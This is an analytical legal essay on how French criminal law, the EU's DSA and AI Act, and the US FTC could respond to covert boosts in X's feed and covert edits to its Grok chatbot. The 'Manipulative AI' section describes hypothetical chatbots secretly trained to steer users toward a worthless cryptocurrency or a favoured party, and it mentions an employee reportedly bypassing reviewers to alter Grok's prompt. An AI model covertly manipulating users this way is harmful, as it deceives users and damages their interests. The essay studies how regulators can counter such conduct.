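| January 2026 | The design of the new Grok-based system | Ranking weights, the model's internal numbers, training data |
| May 2026 | More code and a small demonstration model | Ranking weights, live switches, training code, the full model |
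| August 2026 | Ranking weights and other working settings | The live model, some rules and the instructions for classifying posts |

Twitter said in 2023 that it was withholding the training data and models to protect users' safety and privacy. That reason is legitimate, but, as Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, outsiders without the models cannot run the system to learn why it recommended a particular post. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the releases of 2023 and January 2026 "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). He said they gave a false impression that somebody could use them for an audit.

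The May 2026 release could not be built into a working program. *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, an analysis by the programmer Roberg, found more than 60 named settings without values, including the weights for likes and reports. X's developers did supply a ranking model that people could run on their own machines, but it was a two-layer miniature, according to xAI's *x-algorithm* (2026), and its rankings would not necessarily match those of the much larger live model.

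The August release filled in the ranking weights. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, lists what is still absent, including the live model's numbers and several safety thresholds that X had replaced with 9.99.

Even a complete release of X's code would not prove that its servers were running that code. The 2023 release contained a label that recorded whether a post's author was Elon Musk. The label was for measurement, so it does not prove that X boosted his posts. It is absent from the May 2026 release, but helloai notes that special rules could return through settings that X does not publish. Only deployment and settings logs could rule this out.

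The published code is most useful to investigators as a guide to what to ask for. Bekavac and Mayer started from X's public claims and traced each one to the relevant code, instead of reading all of the some 615,000 lines. This led them to the 13 gaps in the release, and a judge could demand each missing item by name.

### The refusal of July 2025

The prosecutor's office sent X a formal request on 19 July 2025, and X announced two days later that it had refused. X said the authorities wanted its recommendation algorithm and "real-time data about all user posts on the platform", as Belanger reported. But the office said it had asked only for the algorithm and had offered a secure channel for sending it, according to ThePrint's *X says it won't cooperate with 'politically motivated' French probe*. The office also said that investigators were bound by confidentiality and that only those in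 charge of the case would have access, according to Associated Press' *X Says French Accusations of Data Tampering and Fraud are Politically Motivated* (2025).

Neither side has published the request, so outsiders cannot tell which description is right. If prosecutors asked only for code, X's objection about its users' privacy was weak, but the code alone would not have let experts measure the effect of a change. If they also asked for live data on every post, X had better grounds to call the demand excessive. Data from July 2025 also would not have reliably shown how the feed worked before the complaints in January 2025.

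X had called two researchers, Panahi and Chavalarias, biased. Panahi told Reuters that he had no part in the investigation and that X had named him by mistake because he had worked with Chavalarias. Chavalarias did not comment, and X stood by its statement. The prosecutor's office did not respond to the accusation of bias. Bothorel defended the independence of the French courts and, according to Hendrix, asked X whether it thought it was above French, European and even American law.

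X claimed a "legal right" to refuse without specifying it, but may have meant the right not to incriminate oneself. In *Funke v. France* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against France because customs officers had tried to make a man hand over bank statements that might incriminate him. Three years later, in *Saunders v. United Kingdom*, the court said that the right does not generally protect existing documents seized under a warrant. It is not settled how far companies can rely on the right. Under these rulings, French investigators run less legal risk by searching for records than by threatening to punish a suspect for not producing them.

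### Demands, searches and penalties

During a preliminary inquiry, the French prosecutor can require any person or organisation to provide relevant information from a computer system. Anyone who fails to answer risks a fine of €3,750, or €18,750 for a company, which is trivial for X. The penalties are heavier for destroying or hiding evidence of a crime (up to three years in prison and a €45,000 fine) and for withholding the key to encrypted data used in a crime (up to three years and €270,000). There is no public report that X has faced a penalty for its refusal.

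Since May 2026 the investigating judges have had their own power to demand documents, in digital form if necessary, from anyone likely to hold relevant material. The Cour de cassation (2024) confirmed that judges can use this power even to obtain a lawyer's itemised phone bills. The judges could therefore repeat the July 2025 request more precisely, asking for the settings log for particular dates.

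To conduct a search during a preliminary inquiry, police need either the occupant's written consent or permission from a judge who is independent of the prosecutor, but an investigating judge needs neither. Officers may copy data and place it under seal, and they may use a computer on the premises to read files that it can access elsewhere. If they know beforehand that the files are abroad, they must follow the treaties in force. Under the Budapest Convention, police can open non-public files in another member country without asking its government only if someone with the authority to disclose them agrees.

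These limits affect what investigators could have obtained when they searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. Officers could copy on the spot any emails from managers in the United States that were stored on a French employee's laptop. Using that laptop to log in to a code repository on American servers would be much harder to justify without X's consent.

Nothing is publicly known about what investigators took. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) issued its statement during the search and did not mention any seized items. In its reply, as quoted by Cyber Daily, X accused the office of pressuring the company's senior managers but did not say what was taken either. No account has appeared of what X's employees may have said as witnesses in April.

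Investigators also have to examine a system that keeps changing. Le Figaro reported that prosecutors wanted to examine recent changes to X's system and not just an outdated version, according to heise online's *Raid at X in Paris, summons for Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino*. Recent records are easier to find, but the state of the feed in 2026 cannot prove what somebody did to it in 2024. Proving older changes depends largely on whether X kept its logs, which the European Commission ordered it to do for part of the period.

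### How X could contest an expert

While prosecutors ran the case, they could consult any qualified person, and X had little say in the choice. Investigating judges normally appoint experts from official lists and must give reasons for choosing anyone else. They must usually send the appointment order to the prosecutor and the parties, who have ten days to propose other questions or ask for an additional expert from the lists. The parties can later comment on the findings and request a second opinion. A judge who refuses must explain why, and the parties can appeal. A suspect has these rights in full only once placed under formal investigation.

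A claim of bias is more likely to succeed against the expert than against the prosecutor. Florian Y. complained that two prosecutors in his case taught at the university whose marks he had changed. The Cour de cassation replied that this made no difference, because prosecutors do not decide whether an accusation is well founded. X can expect the same answer if it complains about Brousse's book. Experts are different because judges rely on their findings. In *Bönisch v. Austria* (1985), the European Court of Human Rights found a trial unfair because the Austrian court had appointed as its expert the head of the institute whose reports led to the prosecution, and had given him a stronger position than the defence's expert.

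The Austrian case suggests that the judges in Paris should not appoint as experts the researchers who contributed to the file before July 2025. They could still testify as witnesses, and X's lawyers could question them.

### Records in the United States

France and the United States have had a treaty on mutual assistance in criminal cases since 1998. The French authorities send a request to the Justice Department, which can ask an American court to order a company to produce documents. Either country can refuse if a request concerns a political offence or would harm its essential interests.

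The department reportedly refused France's request in April 2026, in a two-page letter from its Office of International Affairs. Petrequin reports that the letter also accused France of misusing its justice system to interfere with an American business. French judges can send a new request, and one limited to the child abuse images might have a better chance because that conduct is also a serious crime in the United States. A request for the ranking code would face the objection the department made in the letter.

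X can still cooperate despite the refusal. American law restricts the disclosure of users' private communications to foreign governments but has no similar rule for a company's own source code. The judges could also question former employees, look for documents that American lawsuits have made public, or ask the Irish authorities for records at X's European headquarters.

A new EU regulation on electronic evidence offers another route. Since 18 August 2026, a judge in one EU country can send a production order directly to a service provider's office or legal representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to comply, wherever it stores the data. If it doesn't, a government can fine it up to 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The regulation covers social networks, among other services. The distortion offence qualifies for any kind of order because its maximum sentence exceeds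 the required three years.

The regulation probably does not reach X's source code. It covers three kinds of data:

- subscriber data, such as a user's name and email address
- traffic data, such as the time and place of a login
- content data, such as messages, pictures and videos

The definition of content data is broad enough to include almost any digital file outside the other two groups, so a prosecutor could argue that it covers a ranking program. But an order normally has to specify a user or an account, which makes little sense for software that ranks everyone's posts. The recitals and procedures also assume that the provider holds evidence about a user, not that the provider is the suspect. Judges might use an order to obtain Musk's private messages on X, if he discussed a boost there, but they would have to get the settings log another way.

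### From an engineer's change to the company and its owner

Even a complete set of technical records might identify only the engineer who made a change. Article 121-1 of the Penal Code provides that people are criminally responsible only for their own acts, so Musk would not be guilty of distorting X's feed simply because he owned the company. The prosecutor has described him as a manager "in fact", a term French courts use for somebody who runs a company independently without holding the formal post. That description helps to show that Musk had the power to order a change, but the prosecutor would still need evidence that he ordered one.

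A person who orders an offence can be guilty as an accomplice and face the same penalty as the person who carries it out, but the wording of the order matters. An order to "multiply my scores by 1,000 and tell nobody" would be strong evidence. A complaint from Musk that too few people see his posts would be much weaker, because engineers could respond by fixing a bug, changing the weights for everyone or adding a secret multiplier. If they chose the multiplier without his knowledge, he intended a larger audience but not the distortion.

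Yaccarino's formal authority might likewise explain why the prosecutor summoned her, but a court could not assume that she knew about every change to the ranking system. Messages might even show that engineers bypassed her and took instructions from Musk.

To convict a company under Article 121-2, judges normally have to identify the governing body or representative that committed the offence on its behalf. They cannot simply combine an engineer's knowledge of the code with a manager's wish for more views and treat the result as the company's intent. An ordinary engineer usually does not represent the company, though a senior one with delegated powers might.

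French courts can treat people as a company's representatives even if they hold no formal post there. In 2021 the Cour de cassation upheld the conviction of the telecommunications company Alcatel-Lucent for bribery in Costa Rica arranged by employees of its subsidiaries. The courts treated those employees as the parent company's de facto representatives. Prosecutors could use similar reasoning if Musk gave orders at X without holding a formal post there, or if staff at one of his companies changed another's system.

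X Corp could also argue that a boost for Musk's personal posts served him and not the company. French courts usually interpret "on its behalf" broadly, and adjusting the feed is part of a social network's ordinary business. The argument would be stronger if the records showed that managers knew the boost was driving users away and kept it only to please him.

The boost reported in February 2023 raises a further problem, because the company was then Twitter, Inc., which merged into X Corp a few weeks later. Since 2020 the Cour de cassation has allowed some companies to be convicted of offences committed by businesses they absorbed. That case law rests on EU rules about mergers, and it is unclear whether it extends to a merger between two American companies.

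## What can regulators do that prosecutors cannot, and the reverse?

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, can demand from X many of the records that a French court would need. It can also order X to change its conduct and fine the company a share of its worldwide turnover without proving that anyone meant to mislead users. Only prosecutors can seek prison sentences for the people who ordered or made a change to the system, and they can pursue conduct from before the DSA applied. The Commission has been investigating X's recommender system since December 2023 and, as of early December 2026, has announced no finding about it.

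### What the DSA requires of a feed

Article 27 requires an online platform to describe in its terms, using plain language, the main parameters of its recommender system. The platform must name the most significant criteria and explain why some matter more than others. A company that ranks posts by predicted likes and replies can comply by saying so, without disclosing the exact weights.

It is less clear whether a multiplier for one account is a "main parameter". X could argue that a rule about one author, among hundreds of millions of accounts, is a detail, but that would be hard to maintain if the rule put the author's posts near the top of most people's feeds.

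The DSA is stricter about hidden penalties than hidden boosts. If a platform demotes a user's posts because it considers them illegal or contrary to its terms, Article 17 requires it to tell the user and give reasons. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled in favour of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, because X had made his account harder to find without properly explaining why. The DSA does not similarly require platforms to tell everyone else when they boost one author.

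Under Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company might have to remove a boost for its owner's political posts if the boost endangered an election, even if the company had disclosed it. The articles apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess "systemic risks", including harm to elections and public debate, every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to the risks, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them.

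The European Commission can use these articles without finding a secret change. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, a statement of 6 November 2026, it objected that TikTok recommends more videos about sadness or body image the more of them a user watches. It also criticised how TikTok had assessed and reduced the risk. The statement does not allege that TikTok hid anything or wanted to hurt anyone.

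One weakness of this system is that companies assess themselves. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that X had built the chatbot Grok into its platform but had not assessed it in any of its three annual risk reports. In one report, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item".

An owner who hides a boost from users is unlikely to list it in a risk report, but the omission could later help a regulator. If the Commission found the multiplier in X's settings log but not in the report, it would have evidence of a poor assessment without having to establish why anyone added the multiplier.

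Article 37 adds an outside check by requiring the largest platforms to hire an independent firm to audit their compliance at least once a year, and to give it access to the relevant data and premises. The auditor could read settings that outside researchers never see. But the platform chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor checking the published list of parameters may not think to look for a rule about one account.

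Article 40 lets researchers request data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025, vetted researchers can also request internal data to study systemic risks. This data may include the results of experiments on users, which researchers could use to measure the effect of a single ranking rule. They would still need to know which experiment to ask about, and a platform can object to a request that would expose its trade secrets.

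### Inspections and explanations

The Commission can make a platform explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender system. Its inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and ask employees to explain the company's algorithms on the spot. It can also order access to databases and software, appoint outside experts to examine them, and require a company to preserve documents.

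A company that refuses to cooperate with an investigation risks a much larger fine under the DSA than in a French criminal case. The DSA allows a fine of up to 1 per cent of annual turnover for giving false information, ignoring a formal demand or resisting an inspection. For a hypothetical platform with an annual turnover of €3 billion, the maximum is €30 million, 1,600 times the €18,750 fine for a company that ignores a French prosecutor's demand for information. The Commission can add up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €411,000 a day in this example.

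The Commission's inspectors have no right to enter offices in the United States, so the Commission has to rely on the threat of fines to obtain records held there. EU courts have also held, in competition cases, that the Commission cannot force a company to give answers that amount to admitting a breach.

### The Commission's proceedings against X

On 17 January 2025, five days after Paris prosecutors received their two reports about X's algorithm, the Commission asked X to provide internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it by 15 February. It also requested access to some of X's technical interfaces so that its staff could see directly how posts and accounts spread. The Commission has not published what X handed over.

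On the same day, the Commission ordered X to keep documents about any changes it made to its recommender algorithms during the rest of 2025. It extended the order to 31 December 2026 after the scandal over Grok's sexual images, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* adds that the order covers all data related to Grok, which should include the history of its system prompts.

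The order may help French judges indirectly, because it requires X to keep records for the Commission that the judges might find a way to obtain. It is less useful for investigating the changes that Bothorel complained about on 12 January 2025, since X would have made them before the order took effect.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. It was the first decision of its kind under the DSA and followed a two-year investigation, as PBS's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025) reports. The Commission found three breaches:

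- X's paid blue checkmark deceived users and exposed them to scams, including impersonation.
- X's public archive of advertisements was not transparent or reliable enough.
- X obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data.

X's poor archive prevented researchers and civil-society groups from examining potential threats, according to Pingen (2026) in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. Researchers could also no longer collect data independently and had to go through a procedure full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

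None of these findings concerns how X ranks posts. The Commission did not decide whether X had boosted anyone, described its ranking honestly or assessed the ranking's effect on elections. The finding on data access is still relevant to covert changes, because limits on access hampered Graham and Andrejevic's study of view counts for Musk's posts.

In mid-July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its transparency duties and giving researchers access to data (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry out the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026), so the deadline falls in mid-January 2027.

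On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced a new investigation of Grok and widened its existing inquiry into X's recommender system (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The wider inquiry includes X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok, according to the full announcement, which IT-Online reprinted. The Commission suspects that X failed to assess and reduce systemic risks, and that it added Grok's features to the platform without first sending the Commission a special risk report.

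A secret boost for Musk would be relevant to the recommender inquiry, but the Commission could find a breach without one if X had not properly examined how its feed might affect public debate. The Commission could also close the inquiry, or accept commitments from X, without saying whether anybody manipulated the feed.

On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle described the Grok investigation as undecided. The older inquiry into illegal content, information manipulation and the recommender system has been open for almost three years. FOX 41 Yakima's *X appeals EU's 120-mn-euro fine over digital content violations* reported in February that this inquiry appeared to have stalled since 2024.

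The European Commission must issue preliminary findings on X's recommender system before it can impose a fine, and there is no public report that it has done so. After such findings, the company can examine the file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). A fine is therefore probably months away at the earliest.

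### Who has to pay the €120 million?

X's owners have challenged the fine at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg. Brandstätter and Crofts (2026), in *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court*, report that the court registered three cases on 16 February 2026. Musk brought one, X.AI Holdings brought another, and X Holdings and X's Irish business, X Internet Unlimited Company, jointly brought the third.

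The appeals will show how far liability under the DSA extends to the person who controls a platform. The Commission treated Musk and several companies as a single economic entity and made them jointly liable, so it can collect the whole fine from any of them. X.AI Holdings objects that the DSA imposes duties on the "provider" of a platform, and that a company does not become a provider by sharing a shareholder with one. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) lists this among the company's eight arguments.

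The DSA's wording gives the objection some support. EU competition law imposes fines on an "undertaking", which the courts have long interpreted as a group of companies under common control. The DSA's article on fines refers instead to the provider. The Commission can answer that an owner could otherwise limit any fine by putting a platform in a company with little revenue of its own.

X.AI Holdings also says that the Commission fined it for a period before it existed, relied on undisclosed evidence and denied it full access to the file. If the court accepts these complaints, X.AI Holdings may escape some or all of its liability even if X did break the rules. Other arguments, such as a claim that the Commission read the ban on deceptive design too broadly, concern the breaches themselves.

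ADF International, a legal campaign group that supports X, presents the case as a fight against censorship in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026). That description fits this decision poorly, because the Commission did not penalise X for leaving any post online. The censorship objection would be more serious if a future decision required X to promote particular political posts less in its feed.

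On 24 September 2026, the United States asked to join the case on X's side. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) argues that the Commission ignored the "corporate veil", the principle that a company's shareholders are not normally liable for what it does. It also complains that the Commission extended its scrutiny to Musk "as a private individual" and to American companies with no connection to the service.

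These points are much stronger for Musk and his other companies than for the Irish business that runs X in Europe. The DSA covers anyone who offers a platform to people in the EU, wherever the provider is headquartered. The Commission replied a day later that it had "a lot of evidence" and would defend its decision, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). There is no public report of a court ruling on the American request or the appeals.

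### Manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act seems to fit a covertly altered chatbot better than the DSA does, but its ban applies only under certain conditions. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must substantially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so.

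Suppose a company secretly trains its chatbot to steer savers towards a worthless cryptocurrency that the company's owner sells. Users who lose their savings have suffered significant harm, and the ban probably applies. Now suppose the company trains the chatbot to describe the owner's favourite party a little more kindly. Some users may vote differently, but none of them has clearly suffered significant harm. The text allows a regulator to point to harm to a whole group of voters, but that harm would be hard to measure.

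The ban covers techniques that aim to distort behaviour or have that effect, so a regulator would not have to prove that the company wanted the harmful result. The ban could also apply to recommender systems that use AI. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Separate rules apply to the makers of general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from these companies, test their models, including through access to the source code, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code for the most advanced models lists harmful manipulation among the risks their makers should assess. xAI signed the code's chapter on safety and security in 2025.

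These powers would be most useful against a bias that a company had trained into its model, because the Commission could compare versions of the model and ask for training records. They are less suited to edits like those made to Grok's system prompt in 2025, which left the model unchanged. For such edits, the Commission would have to examine the chatbot as a separate AI system, or use the DSA if the chatbot was part of a large platform.

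### Deception under American law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive, and it can apply the law to free services.

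The agency has already used this power against Twitter, which secretly used data on its own servers in a way that contradicted what it had told users. Twitter had asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to keep their accounts secure, then used them to target advertising. More than 140 million users gave it this information. In 2022, before Musk bought the company, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million.

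A platform that promised to treat all accounts alike while boosting one could be committing a similar deception. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to users' decisions, for instance because some would have left or refused to pay for a subscription had they known about the boosting.

The FTC would also have trouble imposing a large penalty for a first offence. Twitter paid so much because it had broken a 2011 FTC order, issued after earlier security failures. Without a previous order, the FTC can usually only require a company to change its conduct, although each later breach can cost more than $50,000. Its orders often last 20 years, and in some privacy cases it has made companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data.

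In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven firms, including xAI, to provide information about their companion chatbots. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. Nothing public suggests that either inquiry concerns a secret political change to a model.

The FTC has shown some interest in hidden ranking changes. In February 2025 it invited the public to report platforms that had reduced users' reach because of their opinions, including by "shadow banning" (hiding someone's posts without telling them). A case against X seems unlikely at present. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and his Justice Department is supporting Musk in Luxembourg.

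### Penalties and proof compared

The table compares a French criminal case over a covert change with a case under the DSA.

| | French criminal case | DSA case |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority must prove | That somebody distorted the system or committed another offence | That the platform breached a duty, such as disclosure or risk assessment |
| Intent | Necessary for the tampering offences | Negligence is enough for a fine |
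| Access to systems | Searches, seizures and demands for documents, with limits abroad | Demands for data and explanations, inspections in the EU, retention orders |
| Speed | Almost two years since the first reports, with no trial in sight | Two years to the first fine against X; almost three years without a finding on its feed |
| Personal liability | People who made, ordered or assisted the change | Normally the company alone; Musk is contesting his share of the 2025 fine |
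| Remedies | Confiscation, a ban on an activity, publication of the judgment | Orders to comply, binding commitments, temporary measures, daily penalties |
| Maximum penalty | 10 years in prison for a person; €1.5 million for a company | 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover |

The French figures assume that the court finds the distortion offence and the organised-gang circumstance proven, which allows a company fine of €1.5 million, five times the maximum for an individual. For the imaginary platform with a turnover of €3 billion, the ceiling under the DSA is:

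6% × €3 billion = €180 million

That is 120 times as much. The two ceilings would be equal for a company with a turnover of only €25 million. Convictions on several counts would not close the gap, because a French court that tries several offences together can impose only one fine, up to the highest maximum among them. The court can also confiscate the profits of a crime, but it may be impossible to determine how much profit a political boost produced.

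The fine that X received in December 2025 was 80 times the French maximum. MediaLaws' *€120 million later* points out that it could have been larger. Because the fine was capped at 6 per cent of turnover, the Commission must have relied on a turnover of at least €2 billion. The cap depends on whose turnover counts. If the imaginary platform belonged to a group with a turnover of €30 billion, and the Commission could count the whole group, the maximum would rise from €180 million to €1.8 billion. The General Court's view of the single economic entity could therefore matter more for future cases than for X's.

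### Can both routes run at once?

The Commission's investigation does not stop the French criminal investigation. When the Commission opens proceedings against a platform, national authorities lose their powers to enforce the DSA over the same suspected breaches. The Commission also has exclusive power to enforce the special duties of the largest platforms, including those in Articles 34 and 35. French prosecutors are enforcing the Penal Code, so neither rule removes their powers.

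X could still argue that prosecutors are using criminal law to enforce the DSA. The DSA fully harmonises the rules it covers, so EU countries may not add their own requirements on the same subject. Its preamble lets them apply other national laws that pursue a different legitimate aim. A law against distorting computer systems has such an aim if it protects the reliability of those systems. It begins to look like a national transparency rule if X's only fault was failing to disclose a change to its system.

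This is a problem for prosecutors who want to use Article 27 to show how X's feed was supposed to work. The closer their case comes to punishing a missing disclosure, the more easily X can reply that the matter belongs to the Commission or the Irish regulator. They would be safer with a standard outside the DSA, such as a specific promise X made to its users, or with evidence that somebody evaded the company's own controls.

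The two authorities could also reach conflicting conclusions. Article 82 of the DSA forbids national courts from contradicting a Commission decision on the same matter and requires them to avoid conflicts with a decision the Commission is considering. If the Commission found that X had properly described its ranking system, a French court could hardly convict X for describing it falsely. The court could still find that someone had tampered with the system in another way. If it was unsure whether a ruling would contradict the Commission's decision, it could ask the EU's Court of Justice.

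Another obstacle is the rule against double punishment in Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. EU courts apply it to heavy administrative fines as well as criminal convictions. In 2016 Italy's consumer authority fined Volkswagen €5 million over its diesel software, and Volkswagen appealed. While the appeal was pending, German prosecutors imposed a €1 billion penalty, which Volkswagen accepted. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that Italy could not keep its fine if both penalties punished the same conduct, because the German one had become final first.

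Two proceedings can go ahead despite this rule if the law clearly provides for both, the authorities coordinate closely and the total punishment is proportionate. The Italian and German authorities had not coordinated. Nothing public indicates how closely the Commission and the Paris judges are coordinating.

For now, X has little basis for a complaint under this rule. The 2025 fine, which is not final, concerned checkmarks, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data, and none of the nine French counts covers these. If the Commission also fined X over Grok, it would be punishing a failure to assess the risk of sexual deepfakes, which is not the same conduct as distributing them. A conflict would arise if both authorities punished the same person for the same secret boost.

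If a regulator fines an owner personally, prosecuting him may become harder. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that Italian authorities could fine a company for unpaid tax and then prosecute its managers, because the company and its managers were legally separate persons. If the Commission fined only X's Irish company over a boost, French courts could still try Musk. If it fined Musk personally, as it did in December 2025, he could argue in France that he had already been punished for the same act.

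The French judges might benefit from evidence the Commission has collected. In 1990 the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to give a Dutch investigating judge its inspectors' reports on suspected fishing fraud, unless it had compelling reasons for secrecy. The French judges might use a similar request to get internal documents about X's feed that they cannot get from the United States.

Prosecutors would take a greater risk by using explanations that X's staff had to give to inspectors. In *Saunders*, the European Court of Human Rights found a British businessman's trial unfair because prosecutors had used answers that the law had forced him to give government inspectors.

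### When each route works better

A regulator is better placed than a prosecutor to deal with a feed's effects when nobody can prove who caused them. The Commission could order X to assess and reduce a political tilt even if it came from an engagement target that no one chose for political reasons. The Commission can also keep checking after its decision, while a criminal court normally finishes with a case at sentencing. The DSA's duties are also more predictable, because a company can read in advance that it must describe its ranking parameters, whereas no one can yet say with confidence whether Article 323-2 covers a secret boost.

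But the Commission is a political body as well as a regulator. It negotiates trade with Washington while enforcing the DSA against American companies, and the US State Department has sanctioned Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who often clashed with Musk over EU rules. The Commission says politics will not affect its cases. Vergnolle doubts the DSA can deal with contested subjects such as disinformation if the Commission cannot secure meaningful consequences over child abuse images, where the law is clearest. A secret boost for lawful political posts would be a far more contested subject than such images.

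Investigating judges do not negotiate with foreign governments, and they can question individuals. People directly harmed can join a French criminal case as civil parties and seek damages. An engineer given an improper order may worry more about a personal conviction than about a fine on the company. Someone as rich as Musk could also treat a €120 million fine as a tolerable expense, though the threat of prison is weaker against a person who can stay in the United States.

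Criminal law also applies to services and periods that the DSA's strictest duties do not cover. The Penal Code applies to small social networks, which have no obligations under Articles 34 and 35, and to the boost that Musk's posts reportedly received in February 2023, before X's DSA duties began. But prosecutors may have to spend years proving intent, which a regulator would not need to do.

Some incidents call for both regulators and prosecutors. If an employee evaded xAI's reviewers in May 2025, as the company implied, a prosecutor could pursue that employee, while the Commission could ask X why nobody stopped one person from altering a chatbot on its platform. Neither case would prevent the other, because they would concern different people and different failures.

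## Does prosecuting a ranking change punish speech or routine engineering?

Prosecuting a ranking change could punish speech or routine engineering, depending on which act the law makes criminal. An offence of favouring a candidate would punish an editorial choice, and an offence of changing a feed would apply to every platform that tunes its software. Both objections are much weaker against an offence of lying about a change. In July 2026 a French Senate report recommended clarifying Article 323-2 to cover managers who manipulate their own platform, but did not propose a wording.

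### The feed as its owner's speech

A newspaper can fill its front page with praise for one candidate without committing a crime. Platforms claim the same freedom, and the US Supreme Court largely supported them in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The case concerned Florida and Texas laws meant to stop large platforms from suppressing conservative views. Florida's law barred platforms from using algorithms to raise or lower posts by or about a known candidate.

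The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But five justices gave guidance on feeds such as Facebook's. They reasoned that a company engages in expression, much like an editor, when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, and that a state may not interfere "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". Three other justices dismissed this guidance as non-binding.

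The majority did not rule on feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a company expresses anything when its software simply shows users what they will probably like.

Under this distinction, X's ordinary ranking of posts by predicted likes and replies has the least certain protection. A rule that lifts the owner's favourite candidate is closer to editing because it reflects a person's political judgment. Under American law, a more deliberate and political manipulation may therefore have a better claim to protection, which would make a covert boost harder to punish.

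Claiming a feed as speech can also expose a platform to liability. In August 2024 a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so federal immunity for other people's content did not cover them. The case concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking challenge. X would similarly risk losing its protection as a host in Europe if it claimed its feed as speech. In the Senate report *Rapport d’information*, Lafon, Evren and Robert (2026) want EU law to go further and give platforms and AI developers editorial responsibility for how they configure their algorithms.

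French judges will apply Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects companies as well as individuals. In *Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights treated penalties for what Google did and did not carry on YouTube as interference with the company's own freedom of expression. A state can restrict that freedom if the restriction has a clear basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and is necessary in a democratic society. Necessity includes proportionality, so judges ask whether a milder measure would have been enough.

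In Europe, political balance can be a legitimate aim, although the American majority rejected it as a reason to interfere. In *NIT S.R.L. v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court accepted that Moldova could withdraw a television channel's licence because its news favoured one party. Moldovan law expressly required balance, and the regulator had tried lighter penalties first. Article 323-2, by contrast, does not mention political balance.

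French prosecutors face another difficulty because the offence can carry a prison sentence. The European Court of Human Rights accepts prison for press offences only in exceptional cases, such as incitement to violence. If judges regarded secretly boosting content as political expression, they would struggle to justify imprisonment, especially since the European Commission can order a platform to correct its feed.

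### Secret choices and false descriptions

Secrecy alone does not remove free speech protection. Editors do not have to explain why they put a story on page one, and writers may publish anonymously.

A false description of a ranking system is easier to punish than a change to the ranking. French law requires newspapers to label advertisements that look like articles, but still lets them run the advertisements. A law could punish X for saying that it treats all accounts alike when it does not, without deciding whose posts X may favour. American law punishes fraud and lies to federal investigators, although the Supreme Court held in 2012 that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false.

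Article 10 also protects the public's freedom to receive information. Readers can allow for a newspaper's bias if they know it supports the left, but not for bias in a feed they believe reflects only their own interests. If X told users that its feed reflected only their interests and then told a court that the feed was its political message, judges could reasonably count the deception against X when assessing proportionality.

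### Feeds have no neutral version

X adjusts its ranking weights every few weeks, and engineering has no standard for a correct feed that a prosecutor could use to call one adjustment a distortion. If one post is the newest, another is the most likely to get a like, and a third is the most likely to start a conversation, an honest rule could put any of them first. Even a chronological feed favours people who post 50 times a day over people who post once.

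Comparing a feed with its previous version does not solve the problem, because the size of a change says little about its honesty. A new spam filter can cut an account's audience by 99 per cent overnight. An owner who raises a friend's multiplier by only 5 per cent a week never makes a large change, but after a year the effect is enormous:

1.05^52 ≈ 12.6

A contract is more promising in theory, but X's terms let the company change its service at its discretion. French consumer law treats a clause as unfair if it lets a business change its service unilaterally, with an exception for technical changes that don't reduce quality. Even if a court struck out X's clause, users would have no contractual promise about whose posts appear first.

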